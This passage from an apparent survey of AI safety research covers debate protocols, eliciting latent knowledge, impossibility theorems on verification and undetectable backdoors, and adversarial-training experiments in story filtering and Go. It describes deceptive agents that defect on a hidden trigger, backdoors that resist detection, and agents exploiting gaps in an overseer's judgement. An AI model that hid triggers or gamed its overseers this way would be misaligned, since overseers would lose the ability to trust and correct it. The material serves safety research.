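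RSA-2048 can illustrate this too. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from quick mathematical tests that it is not. Alice divides the range of possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because the smaller prime factor lies in one of the intervals, but neither debater knows which. If Bob has to pick one subclaim to challenge, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, and Alice can then divide that interval again. If he picks a true one, the debate ends with the human confirming that Alice was right about that interval.

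In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test instead, but on many hard questions he would have no such shortcut. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which the critic finds no mistake, because the critic also finds none when the argument is correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's practical work on debate. Obfuscation is also a problem for amplification, because an overseer that tries to establish "this agent never works against us" through thousands of small steps could accept a false conclusion without ever noticing a bad step.

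### Prover-estimator debate

One earlier remedy required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge, which gave up the main advantage of recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change the critic's role. Alice, now called the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice must then choose a subclaim, say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and debate that. If neither can locate a mistake, Bob wins.

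In the RSA example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 0.999. These figures imply that one subclaim is false on average, so they do not support the conclusion that the number is prime. Suppose Alice challenges one figure as too low, and her score is the subclaim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) minus Bob's figure. She gains 0.001 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. Since she does not know which interval contains the factor, her expected score is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999, which is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

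The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a true claim. If the number were prime, all 1,000 subclaims would be true, but Bob could still give each a probability of 0.999. Each figure would be wrong by only 0.001, which is hard to expose, but together they would leave the conclusion unsupported. The result for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs only 900 of 1,000 subclaims to be true would easily hold under Bob's figures. The software equivalent would be tests that overlap enough that the case for the program does not depend on any one of them.

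Under these assumptions, an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and made of solvable subproblems. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The main results treat human judgement as the ground truth and concern problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked with its help. The protocol rejects a true claim when every efficient argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when their arguments are unstable.

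An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). Three of the co-authors found the error, and the revised version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

The protocol is a good reply to obfuscation as a problem for training, but it gives only an average-case guarantee. It aims to train the prover to answer almost all questions from some distribution correctly, and an agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 could pass that test. The stability requirement would also make it difficult to use the protocol to certify an agent. The claim that an agent never causes a catastrophe is false if the agent causes one on a single input, so an argument that checks classes of inputs one by one has the same weakness as the argument about intervals. A stable argument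 would need some slack, perhaps from the wide margin that Christiano wanted around catastrophic actions.

### The diamond in the vault

Debate can also fail if the model knows the fact that matters but people cannot see it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report they published at ARC in December 2021. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. The AI includes a predictor, a model that works out what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted footage and choose the actions whose results look good.

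Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage still shows a diamond, so people approve the plan. But the predictor may have represented the theft internally to work out what the camera would show, and the problem is to extract that information.

An obvious approach is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would supply the training answers in cases where they are confident. The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator answers using the predictor's information about the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both answer every training question correctly as long as people's labels are right. When the thief leaves a picture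 behind, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is there.

More training data helps only if people can label the harder cases correctly. If someone labels a clever theft as safe, training on that label penalises the direct translator and rewards the human simulator. AI assistance would let people judge more cases, but a powerful predictor might still model some cases that people could not understand even with that assistance.

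The same ambiguity affects Hubinger's penalty. When the overseer judges what an agent would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, it needs to base its answer on the agent's internals. An overseer that has learned to give the answers people would find convincing may call the agent safe because people cannot find the dangerous mechanism. The estimated penalty would then be low for a malign agent.

### Looking for a counterexample to every proposal

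ARC worked on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a plausible situation in which the method would produce a human simulator, and the builder has to change the proposal or start again. For example, the builder might favour simple reporters, arguing that simulating a person is complicated. The breaker can answer that the predictor may understand the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them is even more complicated. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, so no experiment is needed at this stage.

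The breaker's "worst case" covers every plausible way that training could turn out, including what kind of model it produces, whereas a worst-case guarantee covers every input that a particular agent might receive.

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) defended this way of working. Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most possible techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano wanted methods that would work however those facts turned out, so that nobody could tell a plausible story in which the method led to egregious misalignment. He acknowledged that this was a much more demanding standard, but argued that researchers can think of one way for a method to fail much faster than they can find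 out how it behaves in practice. He also argued that a method which survives this search for failures has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet study.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Researchers who reject every method with a plausible failure may reject one that would have worked on the networks people actually build. But the usual alternative, testing methods by experiment, is weak for this problem, because testers can tell a direct translator from a human simulator only in cases where they know the truth and the simulated person does not. They can create such cases by hiding facts from the people who label the data, but the most important cases are those where nobody knows the truth. ARC's report contained no method that survived every counterexample, and ARC soon offered prizes for new proposals.

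## 2021 to 2026: what the impossibility theorems show

A counterexample in ARC's game defeats one proposal, and the builder can try another. An impossibility theorem rules out every method of a given kind, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Since 2021 researchers have applied several such theorems to AI safety, mostly to certification. How much each one matters depends on its assumptions about which programs the checker has to judge, what errors it may make and how long it may run.

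### No test works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly, in finite time, whether it has the property. Rice's theorem applies to "it never harms anyone", because that concerns behaviour, but not to "its code contains the word 'while'", which can be decided from the program's text.

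*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no test can correctly report, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Someone with such a test could use it to find out whether any program T halts. They would write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful, and apply the test to it. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

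Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that strict containment is impossible. They concede that an approximate test might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero.

That concession helps less than it seems to, because a test that is wrong about one program in a billion could be wrong about the one developers want to deploy. Whether the test wrongly approves programs matters more than how often it errs. Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" but is right whenever it approves a program.

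Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about alignment. They suppose that there is already a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A verifier would then have to decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies the judge on every input. But a model could contain a copy of the verifier and run it on the model's own code. If the model then misbehaves when the verifier approves it and behaves well when the verifier rejects it, the verifier is wrong in both cases.

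### Building one program with a proof

Developers need only one useful program and a proof that it is safe, not a test that works for every program. In mathematics, for example, no general method can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, but it is easy to prove that 2x = 2y + 1 has none, because the left side is even and the right side is odd.

Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves. They propose starting from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property, and building on them using only operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that all have the property. They conclude that alignment should be built into the architecture, because no general method can check it afterwards.

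They also point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, the question is decidable, because someone could run the judge on all 2^L inputs. But a text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each already allows about 10^2408 inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a network, where the obstacle is the number of inputs.

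An agent calls its network repeatedly, in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every agent to have a limit that forces it to stop, and they argue that this makes alignment decidable. That is true only if the inputs are limited too. For example, a program could take an even number above 2, search for two primes that add up to it, and do something harmful if there are none. It would halt on every input, but it would be safe on every input only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 but have not proved it.

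Another of their proposals avoids verification by running the judge on each output before release and substituting a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. This works for any model that halts, even a malign one, so long as the judge is correct and fast enough. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Christiano hoped to solve this problem with an amplified overseer.

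Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected the idea of restricting which programs people build. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and the whole world as its input. But although a general language lets people write programs that nobody can analyse, they can also use it to write programs that can be verified. For example, engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel written mostly in the general-purpose language C, matches its formal specification.

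The objection is stronger against trained agents, because gradient descent does not produce a proof that the agent is benign. No one yet knows whether developers can train useful agents that have such a proof, and computability theory does not settle the question.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their first version spoke of safety and artificial general intelligence, and the 2026 revision uses more modest words for the same kind of result. The definitions are strict:

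- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain.
- People trust it if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a proof.

In the simplest version of the argument, a system A judges whether programs always halt. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "always halts", G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A cannot output "always halts", because G would then run forever. So G stops, and a person who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, even though A has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to other behavioural properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, assuming that A always halts and does not itself enter such states.

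The theorem does not show that capable agents must be malign. An agent that declines to answer a puzzle about itself does nothing its overseer would reject, yet declining one such puzzle is enough for it not to count as a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that self-referential questions may be realistic for general-purpose systems. An overseer may well have to judge an agent that models the overseer. If the overseer abstains, developers can refuse to deploy the agent and train another.

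A time-limited version of their theorem, about whether a program halts within T steps, is more relevant to oversight. For some programs, an accurate, trusted system has to abstain unless it runs for almost T steps, even though a short proof of the answer exists. A checker with more time can run the program to find out. This fits Christiano's requirement that the overseer be more capable than the agent, but running the program gives the answer for only one input at a time.

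Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the computability argument to systems that change themselves. The paper argues that an algorithm can check a general system at a single fixed instant, but that no algorithm can carry the check forward through the system's changes to itself. Supervision by another general system does not help, because the supervisor raises the same problem. The result does not rule out a chain of overseers, because it concerns methods that have to handle every possible change. Developers could instead refuse any change that arrives without its own proof.

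Under that policy they would turn away some safe improvements, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the general limit in its title. The standard argument for such a limit is by contradiction. If a rulebook certified all safe programs and no unsafe ones, a computer could search for a program's certificate while also running the program on more and more inputs to look for harm. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the computer could decide whether any program was safe, which contradicts Rice's theorem. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must therefore leave out some safe ones. That is tolerable if it still certifies some useful agents.

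### The cost of exact verification

For a network with a fixed size and a limited range of inputs, the question becomes how long verification takes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and output 0 otherwise. This means that it is quick to check whether a particular input produces a forbidden output, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether such an input exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

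The proof has two parts. First, proposed solutions are easy to check. Once someone states which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods quickly settle whether it can produce the forbidden output. Second, ReLU units can imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so anyone can turn a logic puzzle into a network that gives a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

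A network with n units has up to 2^n on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 300-unit networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Checking all 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, would be infeasible, but their algorithm skips most of them and proved several properties of these networks. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They mostly prove that a very small change to the pixels cannot change the label. Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters, and benignness still has no formal specification.

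NP-completeness describes the hardest networks to verify, and developers can train easier ones. A unit that stays on or stays off for every input in the range doesn't add a separate case to check. If 280 of 300 units are stable in this way, only 2^20 patterns remain, or about a million. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers with this aim. Removing most of the connections made some previously intractable checks feasible, and encouraging stable units made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. But a network whose units are all stable is a linear function over that range, so developers can't keep making more units stable without eventually losing capability. The theorem doesn't refute Christiano's 2018 reply that developers can train networks to be easy to verify, but this approach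 has been tested only on small networks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography creates a different obstacle, because it lets people hide things on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. It proves that the company can add a backdoor to any model so that a client who can only query the model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find a trigger without the key, the client would have to forge a signature.

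They also prove a stronger result for certain learning algorithms that use randomly generated features. Here the backdoor stays hidden even from a client who has the weights and the training data, and the company needs to control only the random numbers used in training. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient transparency tool that examines the finished network can detect the backdoor in such models.

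Both results require an attacker who holds a secret. A developer who trains the model and generates the random numbers in-house does not face this attacker. The theorem still rules out a general, efficient test that takes any finished model and certifies that it has no backdoor.

A client may be able to remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that relies on the structure of the correct answers. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 3x, and a model computes it properly except on a few secret inputs. To get f(7) without asking for it directly, the client picks a large random number r, asks the model for f(7 + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If one input in a million is corrupted, the model answers both questions correctly at least 99.9998 per cent of the time. The method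 extends to correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and to some others with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody has shown that the right actions for a capable agent have such a structure.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Their game has four steps:

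1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

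The attacker cannot choose the trigger. Without this rule the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defence would be possible.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender can almost always win when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the strategy in the proof wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time. In this strategy, the defender trains new functions on samples of the suspect function's answers, keeping the samples small enough that most contain no altered input. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function about the input in question, the defender rejects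 that input. Rare backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a function that changes its answer on so few inputs must be unusual for its class.

This strategy takes exponential time. A defender limited to a reasonable (polynomial) time can still defend any efficiently learnable class by running the learning algorithm instead. Some classes are defendable without being learnable, at least in a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared random function.

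When inputs are uniformly random, defending a decision tree takes especially little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. If a backdoor changes the answer on very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the honest tree, so it usually reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore only has to flag inputs that reach a suspiciously deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer.

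The defender loses against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes what practical programs compute. The proof assumes that an attacker can obfuscate a program, scrambling it so that nobody can efficiently tell it apart from another scrambled program with the same behaviour. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network that someone could write by hand. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

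### Would training produce a hidden trigger?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in the informal sense that people cannot work out what it is doing. However, a developer has the whole history of the training run, which might reveal the trigger. Similarly, the defender in their proof could easily find the trigger if given the original key from which the attacker built the function.

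They acknowledge that their analogy is flawed, because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, whereas an agent's condition for defecting would come from its architecture and training. This makes them wary of defences that relearn the function, since the same kind of learning may have caused the problem. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might find the part of a network that detects when it is in training, but few such defences exist.

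Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out one way to create an undetectable trigger. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the training examples cannot teach a model a trigger rule that nobody can efficiently learn. If training does teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

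This is good evidence that gradient descent does not find cryptographic secrets by fitting labels. It helps less with an agent that has never misbehaved, because Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers and the developer has none. An agent also would not have to learn its trigger from labels. The agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 needs to know only the number and how to multiply, and it could learn both from ordinary training data.

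### Prompts and rare behaviours

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make bad behaviour so rare that no prompt brings it out. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components,

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good,

where α is the weight of the badly behaved component. They assume that the two components write noticeably different text, sentence after sentence, by at least some fixed amount. They then prove that some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as P_bad does alone, and that the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

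The argument is Bayesian. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text, so text more typical of P_bad raises the weight of P_bad in what follows. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds in favour of P_bad. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1. If further training cut α to one in a billion, the same shift would take only ten more sentences.

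The theorem requires a bad component that the preceding text can make more likely, and whether real models contain one is an empirical question. People often summarise the theorem too strongly, as showing that some prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a non-zero probability. If a model misbehaves on one answer in a million by an independent random draw, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that probability. A strict limit on prompt length also avoids the theorem's conclusion if α is small enough. And a model that writes something harmful because a user steered it there may be failing without pursuing any goal against its overseer.

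Developers can add filters outside the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses systems that combine such filters with training that never reduces a possible output's probability to exactly zero. It finds that these systems have structural limits when the filters have bounded computing power, as every practical filter does.

### A positive theorem about imitation

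In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a more encouraging result about an agent that imitates a demonstrator, such as a trusted person. The agent acts in a world that never resets, so a single mistake may be permanent. At any step, it can hand over to the demonstrator and learn from what they do.

The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The agent takes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the agent is never more likely to choose an action on its own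 than the demonstrator would be. A malign model in the set can make the agent ask for help more often, but it cannot by itself make the agent do something the demonstrator would never do.

From this, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda derive an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. They also show that requests for help become rare, although the total number can still grow without limit. They do this by proving a finite bound on the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities. If that bound is 1,000, for example, the agent makes on average at most ten million requests in a billion steps, or 1 per cent, and at most 0.1 per cent over a trillion steps.

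The method resembles Christiano's ensemble of a million predictors, which also consulted a person whenever its members disagreed, and it has similar problems. The agent's hypotheses must include the true demonstrator with a reasonable prior weight, and the bound on queries gets worse as that weight shrinks. The calculation over all hypotheses is far too slow to run exactly, and a neural network that approximates it would need its own guarantee. The demonstrator must also be safe to imitate and available whenever the agent asks. The theorem still shows that an agent can learn in an unforgiving world with a limit on catastrophe, provided that it asks for help at the right times.

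### Assumptions and exceptions

| Theorem | Main assumption | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, as applied by Alfonseca and colleagues and Melo and colleagues | One test must give the right verdict on every program | A particular program built with a proof, or a test that may answer "don't know" |
| Panigrahy and Sharan on trusted reasoning | The system never errs and must match people on every provable instance | A benign agent that abstains on some questions |
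| Katz and colleagues on ReLU networks | Exact answers for any network | Networks trained to be easy to verify |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues on undetectable backdoors | An attacker with a secret controls training or its random numbers | Training that the developer controls, or removal without detection for simple functions |
| Christiano and colleagues on circuits | The attacker may choose any circuit of polynomial size, and obfuscation is possible | Learnable classes and decision trees, and perhaps a defender who knows the training history |
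| Wolf and colleagues on prompts | The model contains a distinguishable bad component | Models without such a component, or sufficiently short prompts |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda on imitation (a positive result) | The true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and always available | Harm the demonstrator would also do, and errors in approximating the method |

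## 2022 to 2026: adversarial training put to the test

The theorems do not rule out guarantees for networks that developers have trained with safety in mind, or show how much adversarial training achieves in practice. Redwood Research, an alignment research group, ran an early experiment on this question at Christiano's suggestion.

### A filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues chose a simple stand-in for catastrophe. Their system reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, and it fails if the new sentence adds or worsens a physical injury. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier about a ninth of its size scores each one for injury, until one scores below a strict threshold. As in Christiano's 2016 model, an overseer judges examples only during training. Human contractors served as the overseer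 because nobody had a formal definition of injury that a verifier could use.

The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story extracts and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples meant to fool it, another language model generated 12,514 paraphrases of such examples, and contractors wrote 4,904 more using software that suggested edits. After each round the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, keeping the total number of examples the same.

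For the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long the contractors took to fool the classifiers. With the software, the average rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 31 to 67 minutes). The last classifier also blocked most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. Examples that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training fixed old weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

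Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The researchers collected about 100,000 new extracts, of which 2,447 described injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of these. The first version of the paper reported a failure rate after filtering of 0.003 per cent for the first classifier and 0.002 per cent for the last, with large error bars. At 0.002 per cent, a system that wrote a billion sentences would add an injury in about 20,000 of them. Two failures in 100,000 are compatible with a true rate three times as high.

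Most of the reliability came from the strict threshold. Without a filter, about 2.4 per cent of the sentences described injuries, so even the first classifier cut the rate by a factor of several hundred. The strict threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. This is evidence for Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky that an agent can leave a wide margin around catastrophe with little loss of performance. But a story can nearly always continue without an injury, and the raters judged only one sentence at a time. The margin could reduce performance far more in work like Taylor's example of preventing a nuclear war.

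### Twice the effort

In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler loosely matched the two measurements to the two ways a deceptive agent might defect. The time needed to fool the classifier relates to an agent that waits for a sign that training is over, while the failure rate on ordinary inputs relates to an agent that defects at random. Redwood made modest progress against the first kind of failure and no measurable progress against the second.

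Even the progress against deliberate attack fell far short of a guarantee, since a contractor could still beat the best classifier in under half an hour. If every further stage of training doubled the time, going from 13 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings. A company with a thousand such attackers would still find failures every few hours. There is also little reason to expect the later doublings to be as easy as the first.

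Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", and the team later said the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. Using the editing software, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakable description of a violent death that the classifier gave only a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury. The team found that its small classifier learned little from the adversarial examples. It also suspected that part of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style, which would not help against an attacker who wrote differently. The researchers retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the software, so contractors could use the same tricks repeatedly.

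The team thought better choices might have produced a better result, so it did not take this as a refutation of adversarial training. It also came to think it had picked the wrong kind of catastrophe. The classifier usually failed because it did not recognize that a sentence implied an injury. These failures were benign, and a larger model would make fewer of them without being any better aligned. A closer analogy would be a task on which only a capable system could cause the catastrophe, because a system capable of doing the harmful thing should also be able to learn not to do it. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

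### A superhuman player with a blind spot

If weak understanding was to blame at Redwood, a far more capable system should be harder to fool. The board game Go is a good test of this because Go programs have been much stronger than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, rewarding it for winning. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

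The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

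The new adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

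The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. An expert player on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. A directed search could produce this failure almost at will, but years of ordinary use had given little warning of it. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

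The Go programs that Wang and colleagues' adversary beat all lost because they misjudged the board. KataGo was trying to win, as its developers intended, and never used its skill against them. These losses were therefore benign failures, which a guarantee of benignness would permit. The experiment bears on a different hope, that a system good enough on average will also be good in the worst case. KataGo is extremely good on average, but it still lost to an opponent that searched for its weaknesses.

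The adversary was much weaker than KataGo by any ordinary measure and still beat it reliably. This matters for amplification, which relies for safety on the overseer being more capable than the agent it judges. An agent might find a similar gap in a more capable overseer's judgement, particularly if training rewards the agent for whatever the overseer approves.

### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that contained the ring, and the old adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 per cent when KataGo searched 100,000, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

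In a follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, argued that if robustness was achievable anywhere, it should be achievable in Go. The programs are superhuman, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves, and playing well against a hostile opponent is the whole point of the game. A human expert can also explain to novices how to avoid losing the ring. The researchers tested three defences:

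- KataGo's own adversarial training, which by then had run for more than twice as long.
- Nine rounds in which they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to beat that adversary.
- A Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was the cause of the weakness.

They then trained new adversaries against each one.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
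|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary with the 91 per cent score used a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The others all used versions of the ring. KataGo's developers had added examples of both tricks to its training in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost to another ring.

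The nine-round experiment is the closest to Christiano's original proposal. The final program usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but it lost to the ninth, which it had not trained against, and to a new one trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program. The defence had some effect, since the new adversary won only 4 per cent of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the adversaries' rings differed in ways that matter little to a human player, and the program apparently had to learn each variation separately.

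After nine rounds, the program still had not learned to recognise a ring, which fits Christiano's argument that an ever longer search keeps turning up failures. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack takes little computing, so they had some hope that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover everything. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

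Outside Go too, most published defences have stopped the attacks their designers tested but have done much worse against attackers who adapted to the defences.

### Triggers that the search never finds

Each of these experiments let an adversary practise on inputs that caused failures. If a failure depends on a trigger that nobody finds, this kind of training has no examples of it to train on. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment of 2024, which the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. This behaviour could survive standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

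That last result is worse than a search that finds nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves on a secret phrase and on a few similar phrases. Adversarial training finds the similar phrases and penalises the misbehaviour there. Training can reduce the penalty either by removing the misbehaviour or by restricting it to the exact phrase. Restricting it makes the model look safer in every test that lacks the phrase, although the model still misbehaves when the phrase appears.

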